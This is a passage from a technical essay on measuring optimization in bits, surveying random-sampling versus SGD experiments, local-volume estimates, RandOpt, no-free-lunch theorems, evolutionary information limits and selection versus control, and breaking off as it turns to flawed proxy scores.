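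### Guess and Check

Chiang and colleagues sampled real networks with a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and repeats until a network labels all the training examples correctly. This is threshold sampling in weight space. They used LeNet, a small image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. Each training set had 2 to 32 images from two classes of either MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

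The network was flexible enough to fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. But the training sets had to be tiny, because random labels match 32 correct ones only once in about four billion (2^32) tries.

Guess and Check reached a test accuracy similar to SGD's, but only when the team compared networks with similar training loss. In their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching, since most of the random networks that fit the data have a higher loss. This matters a lot if we want to use the sampling model to predict the outcome of training, because we then need to compare a typical draw with a typical training run.

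For larger training sets, the team switched to methods that change one weight at a time or try random neighbours of the best network so far. These also generalized about as well as SGD. But they are forms of local search and, as acknowledged in the slides, do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

Peleg and Hein then showed that even the match between SGD and Guess and Check depended on a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, using 16 training images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images and Guess and Check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while Guess and Check's accuracy did not change.

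Random sampling doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because multiplying all the weights in one of LeNet's layers by the same positive number doesn't change the labels it predicts. Scale matters a great deal for SGD, because large weights produce very confident outputs. As soon as the labels are right, the loss and its gradients are close to zero, and training practically stops.

Another experiment started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had already found. These networks made no training errors, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So, at least for these small training sets, SGD tends to find a small subset of the networks that fit them, and that subset has unusually high test accuracy.

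Peleg and Hein also used random networks to separate the optimizer's bias from the architecture's. They attributed the effect of a design change to the architecture if it appeared in both random and trained networks, and to the optimizer if it appeared only in trained ones. Widening the layers made networks trained with SGD more accurate, but random networks stayed about as accurate and about as likely to fit the data. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Adding layers made random networks worse and left SGD-trained networks the same or worse, so Peleg and Hein attributed that harm to the architecture. They did not conclude that depth is bad in general, since deep networks do well with enough data.

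### Larger training sets

There is a theoretical reason why sampling might generalize well when the training set is larger. Suppose a random network fits *m* training examples with probability 2^−*k*. Guess and Check then takes about 2^*k* draws and gains about *k* bits. A network that is wrong on a share ε of all cases fits *m* random examples with probability (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). By the union bound, the chance that any such network is among the 2^*k* draws and passes the check is at most

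$$2^k e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

This is small once ε is slightly above *k* ln 2/*m*, so the winner's error on new cases is very unlikely to be much higher than that. If fitting 10,000 examples takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 7%. If the labels were coin flips, fitting them would take about 10,000 bits, and the limit would be a useless 69%.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trace this argument to two papers from 2024 and connect it to simplicity. Random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, so a simple pattern takes few bits to find. They consider simplicity the better explanation. Whether a network "generalizes well" depends on the cases used to test it, and can't be determined from the training data alone.

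They also measured how the comparison changes with the amount of data. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and learned to recognize all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Direct sampling was infeasible even with 30 training images, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a statistical physics method for estimating how many states of a system have a given property.

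The algorithm walks through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate *g* of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move from a combination with estimate *g* to one with estimate *g*′ with probability min(1, *g*/*g*′), then raises the estimate for the combination it ends up in. The walk therefore avoids common combinations and reaches very rare ones. Once it visits all of them about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The most common test accuracy among networks without training errors is the one random sampling would typically produce.

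| Training images | MNIST, random (%) | MNIST, gradient descent (%) | Fashion-MNIST, random (%) | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

These figures are for the smallest of three networks. Its gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to about 14 on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST, and the other two networks show broadly the same trend. The convergence is less clear in the ratio of errors. On MNIST, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

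Pakman and colleagues suggest that the trend could reconcile two conflicting results. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images and found that SGD was clearly better than random sampling. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability*, used more data and estimated volumes with techniques from molecular simulation. They found that the kinds of networks that take up the most parameter space at a low training loss generally outperform those that SGD finds, especially when the layers are narrow.

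Both sets of experiments are consistent with the answer depending on the data, though 600 images and two-valued weights are very different from modern training conditions. Extending the method will be slow, since the longest of these runs took 645 hours.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) found that gradient descent has only a modest bias towards solutions with larger volumes. Some solutions with very small volumes generalized better than those with the largest volumes, but training was unlikely to find them.

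### The volume around one trained network

None of these experiments gives a number of bits for a language model, but Scherlis and Belrose estimated one for Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights. They measured its local volume, which is the baseline probability of drawing weights in the region around the trained ones where the model behaves almost identically. They counted behavior as almost identical if the average KL divergence between the predictions of the trained model and those of the model with the drawn weights was below 0.01 nats.

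To estimate the volume, they start at the trained weights, pick a random direction, and search for the distance *r* at which the divergence reaches the limit. In *n* dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of *r*^*n* over all directions, so they average over a sample of directions. (With a Gaussian baseline, they add up the baseline density along each line instead of using *r*^*n*.)

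The resulting probability was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10, or about 3.32, converts this to roughly 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 bits per weight.

The true number of bits is probably lower, because random directions miss most of the volume. In the stretched bowl with 1,000 dimensions, the region below a given error extends ten times as far along the 500 flat directions as along the 500 steep ones, so its volume is 10^500 times that of a ball with the shorter radius. But a random direction mixes all 1,000, and the steep half ends the search at about 1.4 times the shorter radius. Raising that ratio to the thousandth power gives a volume only about 10^148 times the ball's. A typical volume estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 10^352, which makes the bit count too high by nearly 1,200.

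The method is unbiased, so averaging over enough directions would give the right answer. But nearly all of the average comes from directions so rare that no feasible sample contains one, so in practice the method underestimates the volume. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^*m* is at most 1 in 10^*m*, so large overestimates are extremely unlikely. In effect, the method gives a lower limit on the volume and an upper limit on the bits.

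Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by choosing flat directions more often and correcting for that choice. They find these directions using statistics that Adam, a variant of SGD, already collects during training. This gave larger volume estimates for Pythia, but they don't know how much volume the estimates still miss.

Even an exact local volume would give more bits than Yudkowsky's measure, because he would include every network that does at least as well, whereas local volume includes only near-copies of one network. For example, we can reorder 1,000 neurons in a hidden layer in about 10^2,568 ways without changing what the network computes, and nearly all of these versions lie outside the local volume. Including them would subtract only about 8,500 bits. Including equally good networks that behave differently might subtract far more, but nobody knows how much of weight space they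 fill.

The number of bits also depends on how much divergence is permitted. In the Pythia measurements, the volume was roughly proportional to the permitted divergence raised to the power *n*/2, so permitting a tenth as much divergence would add about 50 million bits.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalized poorly. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they measured behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two networks performed equally well.

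The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the training. It fell below the other network at around 30,000 steps, when their performance on new images also began to diverge. This supports a link between overfitting and small volume, but both volume estimates are lower limits, and their errors may differ. Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis and say that no specific version of it is yet confirmed or refuted.

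### Guessing near a pretrained model

Random guessing works much better around a model already trained on a large body of text. Gan and Isola added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of such models. They define solution density as the share of these perturbed copies that improve on the original by at least a chosen margin.

They tested 500 copies of each Qwen2.5 model, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On the Countdown puzzles, it rose from 8% to 60%.

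Shares near one half need some caution, because if the noise did nothing to a large model and its measured accuracy varied by chance, about half of the copies would still match or beat the original. Two other findings are better evidence. The share of copies that gain at least five percentage points also rises with model size, and the best copies do well on new questions.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that continues simple curves. Without pretraining, no small change to the weights produced a good continuation of a straight line. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, some random changes did. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and random changes did not improve it.

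Their training method, RandOpt, works as follows:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the pretrained model and add independent random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Have all 50 answer each new question, and return the most common answer.

Keeping 50 of 5,000 copies selects the top 1%, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of optimization. Keeping only the best copy would be about 12.3 bits. Some of this selection is for luck instead of skill, because the standard error of a copy's accuracy on 200 questions can be as high as 3.5 percentage points.

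Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO and with evolution strategies (ES), giving each the same training computation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of their six models. The last two columns are based on a vote over 50 answers, and the others on a single answer.

| Model and task | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, with vote | ES, with vote |
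|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5 billion, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 3 billion, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 8 billion, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 0.5 billion, GSM8K | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 3 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Llama 8 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 |

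RandOpt matches or beats the single-answer methods in most of these rows, but the vote gives it an advantage. When evolution strategies also used a vote, they did better than RandOpt on GSM8K for all six models. RandOpt was also weaker on some other tasks, such as putting the sentences of a story in order, where the 3-billion-weight Qwen model scored 56.5% with RandOpt and 64.5% with evolution strategies.

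Voting alone doesn't explain the gains, though. Voting over the unmodified 3-billion-weight model's own answers raised its Countdown score only from 10.0% to 12.8%.

Much of RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K came from formatting. The checker accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and the original model often solved a problem but put the answer in the wrong place. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, RandOpt fixed the format on 19.0% of test questions and the answer itself on another 12.3%, so about three fifths of the newly correct answers were formatting repairs. It also got 0.7% of questions wrong that the original model had got right. GRPO's gains also came largely from formatting, so the problem is as much with the benchmark as with RandOpt.

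The number of bits is small because the baseline is the neighbourhood of a pretrained model that already works, not because a good language model is easy to find by chance. Measured against random weights, any of the 50 selected copies would have an enormous number of bits, and gradient descent supplied nearly all of them during pretraining. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried.

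Similar accuracy also doesn't show that RandOpt and reinforcement learning find the same kinds of models. The perturbed copies were specialists, and those that gained most on one task tended to get worse at others. Mingard and colleagues compared the individual answers of trained and random networks, but nobody has done this for RandOpt and reinforcement learning.

RandOpt also takes a lot of compute to use, because all 50 selected models must answer each question before the vote. Gan and Isola reduced this compute by distillation, which means training one model to imitate the answers of the selected 50. Distillation raised the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the full vote's 76.4%.

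*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) searches for a single good copy with Bayesian optimization, which, unlike RandOpt, uses the scores of earlier guesses to choose the next one. The method fits a statistical model to those scores and picks each candidate by weighing a high predicted score against the chance to learn about an uncertain region.

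In a follow-up, *Iterative RandOpt* (2026), Gan and Isola repeat the procedure. They perturb a model, select the best copies, distil them into one model, and perturb that model. After four rounds, a 7-billion-weight OLMo model solved 92.9% of GSM8K questions on its own, while evolution strategies levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. Each round samples guesses around the previous round's result, so later guesses come from a better baseline than the first ones.

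## Repeated selection, evolution and search with feedback

A second round of guesses near the first round's winner usually gives a better result than adding the same number of guesses to the first round. Breeding, natural selection and many search programs benefit from this.

### A hundred-digit string

Suppose the target is one particular string of 100 binary digits. Blind sampling needs about 2^100 draws to find it, or 10^30.

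Now try hill climbing from a random string, flipping one randomly chosen digit at a time and keeping only improvements. The score is the number of digits that match the target. If *j* digits are wrong, a flip has a chance of *j*/100 of correcting one, so the next improvement takes 100/*j* evaluations on average. A random string starts with about 50 wrong digits, so the whole search takes about

$$100\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{49}+\dots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)\approx 450$$

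evaluations. Both methods end at the same string, which carries 100 bits either way.

The flipping search slows down as it improves. It reaches 90 correct digits, or about 56 bits, after about 160 evaluations, and the last ten digits take another 290 because most flips spoil a digit that was already right. Flipping each position once, in order, would get all 100 digits right in 100 comparisons. This is one bit per comparison, the most that yes-or-no answers allow on average, apart from a small constant.

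The search depends on partial credit. If the target scores 1 and every other string scores 0, no flip improves the score unless the string is already one digit away from the target, so a search that starts further away never moves. If it also accepted flips that leave the score unchanged, it would wander at random and take at least as long as blind sampling.

For partial credit to help the search, nearby strings must also have similar scores. Shuffling the original scores, from 0 to 100, among the strings leaves every score exactly as rare as before. One string still scores 100, a hundred strings still score 99, and so on. But a string that scores 99 is now probably nowhere near the target, and its neighbours are no better than any other strings. Averaged over all shuffles, the flipping search has no advantage over blind sampling.

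### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this result in 1997. Their no-free-lunch theorems apply to search methods that never evaluate the same candidate twice, when the candidates and possible scores are both finite in number. All such methods have the same average performance after any given number of evaluations, if the average gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to candidates.

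If all assignments of scores to candidates are equally likely, the scores seen so far contain no information about the score of an untried candidate. Each new evaluation is then a random draw, whichever candidate the method picks. On average, any search method that never repeats a candidate therefore does exactly as well as blind sampling without repeats.

A method that beats blind sampling on some assignments of scores must therefore do worse than blind sampling on others. Its advantage comes from choosing the next candidates in a way that suits how scores vary across the space, so a figure such as "one bit per evaluation" applies to a method on a particular class of problems.

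The theorems do not imply that all methods are equally good in practice, because they average over every possible way of assigning scores, and nearly all of these are highly irregular. There are 2^(2^100) ways to give each 100-digit binary string a score of 0 or 1. There are fewer than 2^(10^10) computer programs of up to a gigabyte, so nearly all of these assignments are too irregular for any such program to compute. Scores that come from physics, or from a formula someone wrote down, are among the few that such a program can compute. The theorems also do not cover methods that receive more than scores, such as those that use backpropagation to obtain slopes.

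The theorems would count against evolution, as people sometimes argue they do, only if the fitness landscape resembled a random shuffle. It does not resemble one, since an organism with one changed gene usually works about as well as its parent, while one with a random genome would not live at all.

### Ten rounds of best-of-8

On the 100-digit string, improvements become rarer as the search proceeds. Suppose instead that fresh variation is always available. The search starts with a score of zero. In each round, it produces eight candidates by adding independent normal changes (mean zero, standard deviation σ) to the current score, and keeps the best.

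The best of eight normal draws averages 1.42σ above the mean, so ten rounds gain about 14.2σ. A single round of best-of-80, with the same number of evaluations, gains only 2.4σ.

The number of bits of optimization in a 14.2σ result depends on the baseline. A single normal draw would reach 14.2σ about once in 2^151 tries, which suggests 151 bits. But the process takes ten steps, and ten random steps without selection would spread the score with a standard deviation of √10σ, or about 3.2σ. Since 14.2σ is 4.5 of those standard deviations, they would reach it about once in 300,000 tries, so the result carries about 18 bits against this baseline.

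| Count | Bits |
|---|---|
| Ten rounds of best-of-8, against a single draw | 151 |
| Ten rounds of best-of-8, against ten unselected steps | 18.2 |
| KL divergence of the ten rounds, added up | 17.4 |
| KL divergence of the final score from ten unselected steps | 14.9 |
| KL divergence of one round of best-of-80 | 4.9 |

The second figure is close to the sum of the KL divergences, at 1.74 bits per round. The first is far too high as a measure of what selection contributed. The ten rounds contain 8^10, or 2^30, possible lines of descent, and a line chosen blindly is a walk of ten unselected steps. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 2^30 lines gains more than 40 bits against that baseline is below one in a thousand, so selection can't have supplied 151 bits.

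The single-draw baseline also gives very different bit counts for identical rounds. The first round adds 3.7 bits and the tenth adds 28, although both select the best of eight candidates produced by the same kind of variation.

The baseline for a multi-step process should therefore take the same steps without selection. To measure what dog breeders achieved, for example, we should compare a chihuahua with the descendants of wolves that bred at random for as many generations. A single draw is still the right baseline for measuring how unlikely a chihuahua would be among a wolf's pups, which comes to an enormous number of bits.

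Even with the better baseline, a process can move further but achieve fewer bits of optimization. Using the same 80 evaluations for forty rounds of best-of-2 would gain 22.6σ instead of 14.2σ. But forty steps without selection also spread further, so more of that distance comes from variation, and the result amounts to only about 12 bits against that baseline.

The gain also depends on when selection happens. If we ran eight separate walks of ten steps and selected only at the end, we would still use 80 random changes, but the best walk would average only 4.5σ. Selecting at every step multiplies that gain by √10, the same factor that *The power of selection* found for choosing ten parts separately instead of choosing among finished wholes.

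### A speed limit for natural selection

Evolution has run for billions of generations, so even a small gain per generation would add up, and biologists have long asked how small that gain is. Yudkowsky gave a simple argument for a low limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children on average and the population stays constant, all but two of the children must die or fail to breed. Only one child in eight reproduces, which is 3 bits of selection pressure. He put the limit for mammals at about one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

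The argument holds for asexual organisms. Suppose each has two offspring and the fitter half of the offspring survives. Without culling, *N* initial organisms would produce *N* × 2^*T* lines of descent after *T* generations, each an unselected series of mutations. The union bound limits the average gain of the best line to *T* + log₂ *N* + 1.44 bits, which approaches one bit per generation in the long run.

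The argument fails for sexual reproduction because a child combines two lines of descent. The physicist David MacKay compared sexual and asexual reproduction in a 1999 model, which he later included in a textbook on information theory. Each genome has *G* sites, each with a good or a bad variant, and fitness is the number of good variants. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survives. With sex, a child takes the variant at each site from one of its two parents at random.

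If a share *f* of the variants is good, the number of good sites differs between individuals with a standard deviation of about √(*Gf*(1 − *f*)). Keeping the better half of a normal distribution raises its mean by 0.80 standard deviations. The survivors are more alike than the whole generation was, and recombination restores only part of the lost variation each time, which lowers the steady gain to about 0.62. The share of good variants therefore rises each generation by

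$$\Delta f \approx 0.62\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{G}}.$$

Starting from random genomes, where *f* = ½, the population reaches *f* = 1 after about 2.5√*G* generations. With 10,000 sites, this takes about 250 generations. The finished genome carries 10,000 bits, so the average gain is about 40 bits per generation. A population without sex would need nearly 10,000 generations.

Commenters cited MacKay's work to dispute Yudkowsky's post, and Yudkowsky added a note that a simulation had not supported his argument. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts that, with random mating, perfect selection and many beneficial mutations, the gain can grow as the square root of genome size.

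MacKay's result holds only if the population is large enough not to lose good variants by chance and fitness is additive, meaning that a good variant helps by the same amount whatever the other sites hold. If variants help only in particular combinations, recombination breaks up successful combinations as well as creating them. Real genomes have both kinds of effect, so although the model refutes a universal limit of one bit per generation, it doesn't give us the rate for mammals.

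### Information from many small biases

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives a more general limit. It uses the kind of baseline that suits the ten rounds of best-of-8: neutral evolution, which has the same mutation, random drift and reproduction as evolution under selection but no differences in fitness. The information that selection has accumulated is the KL divergence between the distributions that evolution produces with and without selection. If selection fixes *n* sites of a DNA sequence, each with one of four letters, and leaves the rest random, the genome holds 2*n* bits.

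We can measure this information in the state of the whole population (the frequency of every genotype), in a genome drawn from it, or in a physical trait. The information in the trait can't exceed the information in the genome, which can't exceed the information in the population. An upper limit on the information in the population therefore applies to the genome and the trait too.

Let *x*_*g* be the share of the population with genotype *g*, and let *w*_*g* be its relative fitness, the expected number of its offspring divided by the population average. Hledík and colleagues define the cost of selection as

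$$C = \sum_g x_g\,w_g \log_2 w_g.$$

This is the KL divergence between choosing a parent with selection and choosing one without. If half of the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average, *C* is 1 bit. In a population of *N*, the information gained in one generation is at most

$$kN\langle C\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote an average over possible population states. The factor *k* is 1 without sex and 2 if selection acts on the choice of both parents.

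The proof adds up the KL divergence of a whole evolutionary history in two ways. Going forwards, it is the divergence of the starting state plus what selection adds in each generation. Going backwards, it is the divergence of the final state plus the divergence in the paths that led there. The divergence in the paths can't be negative, so the final state's divergence can't exceed the starting state's divergence plus what selection added. In the ten rounds of best-of-8, selection adds 17.4 bits, of which 14.9 are the final score's divergence from the baseline and 2.5 are divergence in the paths that led to it.

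In Yudkowsky's example, the most successful couple could have eight times the average number of surviving children, which limits *C* to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. His selection pressure is thus the largest possible *C*, and he assumes in his speed limit that a whole population can gain at most *C*. The proven limit is *kN* times as large, or 60,000 bits per generation for 10,000 sexually reproducing animals.

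This is less surprising given that a plant breeder who measures *N* plants has *N* results to learn from, and the limit allows at most *kC* bits for each. But populations reach this limit only when selection on each site is weak. MacKay's asexual population gains about one bit per generation, while the limit for a population of 1,000 under the same culling is 1,000 bits.

Strong selection is wasteful. Suppose a beneficial variant starts as one copy in an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. To guarantee that it does, selection has to let only its carrier reproduce. This takes log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of selection and gains 6.6 bits of information, which is one bit per bit of selection. Very weak selection can gain up to 100 bits of information per bit of selection, because all 100 choices of a parent in each generation are biased slightly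 in the same direction. But doubling a variant's chance of taking over from 1% to 2% adds only 0.006 bits, so a large total requires many sites.

Hledík and colleagues calculate how fast humans could have gained information. Filling a tenth of the genome's capacity would take 6 × 10^8 bits, which the limit would allow in a million generations with an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation. (By their weak-selection formula, that cost corresponds to a fitness variance of about 0.04, though the paper gives 0.018.) They consider it unlikely that humans gained information this fast, since some selection was strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

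### Keeping what selection has gained

Mutation continually erases information, so evolution requires continued selection just to preserve existing adaptations. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't, because a selected candidate does not degrade.

Consider one site with two variants and a mutation rate of μ per generation. Under strong selection, the population removes each harmful mutation soon after it appears. This maintains about

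$$\frac{\ln 2}{\mu}$$

bits per unit of cost. Weak selection leaves the worse variant common but slightly less common than chance would make it, and maintains up to

$$\frac{N}{\mu(1+4N\mu)}$$

bits per unit. For a population of 100 and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, these come to about 6,900 and 960,000.

Hledík and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds when many sites evolve together. They simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 sites, free recombination and a mutation rate of 1 in 2,000. Each good variant raised fitness by 1%. At each site, the good variant ended up present only about two thirds of the time instead of half, which amounts to 0.088 bits of information. Together the sites held 88 bits, which took 0.0012 bits per generation to maintain. Using strong selection to keep 88 sites almost perfectly correct would hold the same information but take about fifty times as many bits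 per generation.

In simulations with 10,000 sites, however, efficiency fell once the cost reached about 0.1 bits per generation, because good variants were often lost when they shared a genome with bad ones. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Populations without recombination did worse at every cost, and earlier work by Chris Watkins showed that they can't maintain more than about ln(*N*)/μ bits, however strong the selection.

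Unlike the limit on accumulation, these maintenance formulas come from particular models, and nobody has proved a general limit on maintenance. For typical populations, *N*/μ is much larger than the genome, so something else must limit how much information real genomes hold.

### Selection and control

Hledík and colleagues took their measure of cost from control theory, the study of how to steer a system while it runs. Natural selection resembles steering if we look at the whole population, which has a single history. For one organism or one machine, steering and selecting are quite different activities, and Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimization" blurs the difference between them.

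A selection process can construct any candidate, evaluate it and try another, and only its final choice matters. Demski's main example of a control process is a heat-seeking missile, which takes one path through the world. It receives partial information along the way, every turn affects what it can do next, and the result is known only when it is too late to change anything.

The sampling model cannot explain a guided missile's accuracy. Suppose an unguided missile is equally likely to land anywhere in a circle 10 kilometres across, and a guided one hits a target 10 metres across within that circle. The target covers a millionth of the area, so a hit amounts to 19.9 bits of optimization. The sampling model gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, because the missile tried only one candidate.

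The baseline is also less certain for a controller than for a selection process, where we can often list the candidates and compare the winner with a random one. For the missile, we have to imagine the paths it could have taken and decide whether an unguided missile flies straight, turns at random or stays on the ground.

Many systems both select and control. A chess program plays a game in which no move can be taken back, but it chooses each move by searching through thousands of continuations. We judge it as a selector by the positions it finds in its own model of the game, and as a controller by whether it wins. Selection can also produce controllers, as when evolution produces an animal. And a good search method must decide which candidate to evaluate next, and it can't recover the computing time spent on a bad choice. Manheim accordingly places gradient descent somewhere between selection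 and control in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, though he counts nearly all its uses as selection.

Demski did not find a definition that separates selection from control in every case. Feedback quality doesn't distinguish them, because gradient descent often selects on noisy scores, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. A better test is whether only the end result counts or every step does. By that test, a gambler choosing repeatedly among slot machines is a controller, even though the machines never change, because each bad choice costs money. But the test doesn't fit evolution, which Demski considers a clear case of selection, yet which operates on live organisms and never delivers a final answer.

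### What one observed bit can do

A controller gets its bits of control by making its actions depend on what it observes. In the simplest example, a hidden coin is 0 or 1, the controller chooses 0 or 1, and a lamp lights if the two differ. If the controller can't see the coin, the lamp's chance of lighting is one half whatever the controller chooses. Once it sees the coin, it can decide whether the lamp lights, so one observed bit gives it one bit of control.

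Wentworth conjectured that this rate is the maximum, so that observing *b* more bits can never add more than *b* bits of optimization. To make the conjecture precise, he imagined giving the controller a random goal and asked how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. In 2023 he and his commenters found that the conjecture is false.

Their counterexamples work like locks. Suppose a controller enters a 1,000-digit binary number into a machine, and a hidden coin flip determines whether the machine accepts only even numbers or only odd ones. The machine displays the number if it accepts it and displays zero otherwise. A controller who sees the coin can set the last digit to match and choose the other 999 freely, which gives 999 bits of control. A controller who can't see the coin has a number accepted only half the time, which gives about 500 bits. Observing one bit therefore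 adds about 499 bits of control, and longer numbers would make the gain arbitrarily large.

A password has an even greater effect. If a device passes on a million-bit message only when a 50-bit password is correct, someone without the password has about a billionth of a bit of control over the output. Learning those 50 bits raises their control to a million bits.

The controller already knew what message it wanted and how the device worked, and someone had built a device that copies messages, so the observation doesn't supply those million bits. The password only lets the rest take effect. Locks exist, and so do chemical reactions that need one particular catalyst, though locks are artificial and most of nature may not work this way.

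There is still a limit if we use Yudkowsky's count, which is never negative. Observing *b* bits can multiply average optimization power by at most 2^*b*. Suppose the observation has 2^*b* equally likely values. A controller who can't see it can guess the value and act on the guess. The guess is right with probability 1/2^*b*, so this controller averages at least 1/2^*b* of the optimization power of one who can see it. In the machine with even and odd numbers, one bit doubles average optimization power.

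### Baselines that restore the one-for-one rate

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had proved a one-for-one limit years earlier, for a controller that tries to reduce entropy. Let *X* be the initial state of a system, *A* the controller's action and *Y* the final state. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*A*) measures how much the action reveals about the initial state, and it is zero for a "blind" controller. The reduction in entropy then satisfies

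$$H(X)-H(Y)\;\le\;\Delta_{\text{blind}}+I(X;A),$$

where Δ_blind is the largest reduction any blind controller could achieve from any distribution of initial states.

The argument in *Proof Explained* starts with the cases in which the controller takes one particular action *a*. In those cases, the controller acts exactly like a blind controller that always takes *a*, so the entropy falls by at most Δ_blind. The initial states in those cases are already less varied than initial states overall, because the controller chose *a* in response to them. Averaged over the actions, this lowers the initial entropy by exactly *I*(*X*;*A*).

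The words "from any distribution" are essential. *Proof Explained* describes a system whose state is a string of digits. If the action matches the string, the system resets to all zeros. If not, it jumps to a random string other than all zeros. Suppose the strings have 1,000 digits and the system starts in one of two known states with equal probability. A controller who sees the starting state can always reset the system, which reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller guesses wrong half the time and leaves about 501 bits of entropy. Observing one bit therefore lowers the final entropy by about 501 bits compared with acting blind from the same starting distribution.

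The theorem still holds because it uses a higher baseline. A blind controller that starts from a single known state can always match that state and keep the entropy at zero, so Δ_blind is 0 in this system. The sighted controller reduces entropy by 1 bit, the most the theorem allows with one bit of information.

*Do-Divergence* obtains the one-for-one rate from a different baseline. It compares a controller with one that takes each action just as often but ignores its observations. The KL divergence between the two controllers' outcome distributions is at most the mutual information between actions and observations. This is because making actions independent of observations changes their joint distribution by a KL divergence equal to that mutual information. The outcome depends only on the actions and observations, so its distribution can't change by more.

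The post applies this to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door to gather all the molecules of a gas on one side of a box. If the demon opened and closed the door equally often but at random, each molecule would be equally likely to end up on either side. Sorting *n* molecules changes the distribution by about *n* bits, so the demon's actions must contain at least *n* bits of information about what it has observed.

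With the same baseline, the machine that accepts even or odd numbers gives a divergence of 1 bit. The blind controller already has the goal and enters the right 999 digits, but it picks the last one at random, so it succeeds half the time. A controller that sees the coin always succeeds. The other 498 bits are no longer counted because they did not come from seeing the coin.

Best-of-*n* sampling fits this description too. Its observations are the *n* scores, and its action is to pick one of the *n* candidates. Each candidate is equally likely to be picked, so the pick has log₂ *n* bits of mutual information with the scores. A controller that ignores the scores and picks uniformly at random returns an ordinary draw from the baseline. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the baseline therefore cannot exceed log₂ *n* bits. For 1,024 draws, the divergence is 8.56 bits and the bound is 10.

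## What happens when the score is a flawed proxy

When the score is only a proxy, some bits of optimization raise it by increasing its error rather than the true value. Alignment researchers use the sampling model mainly to work out how many bits do this, so they can judge when a measure will fail once people optimize for it. The answer depends on how common very large errors are and whether the errors are related to the true value.

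### Normal errors

Let *V* be a candidate's true value and *X* the proxy's error, so that the proxy score is *U* = *V* + *X*. Suppose that under the baseline *V* and *X* are independent and normal with mean zero. Among candidates with proxy score *u*, the density of the true value *v* is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

This is a normal curve in *v*, and its centre is the average true value:

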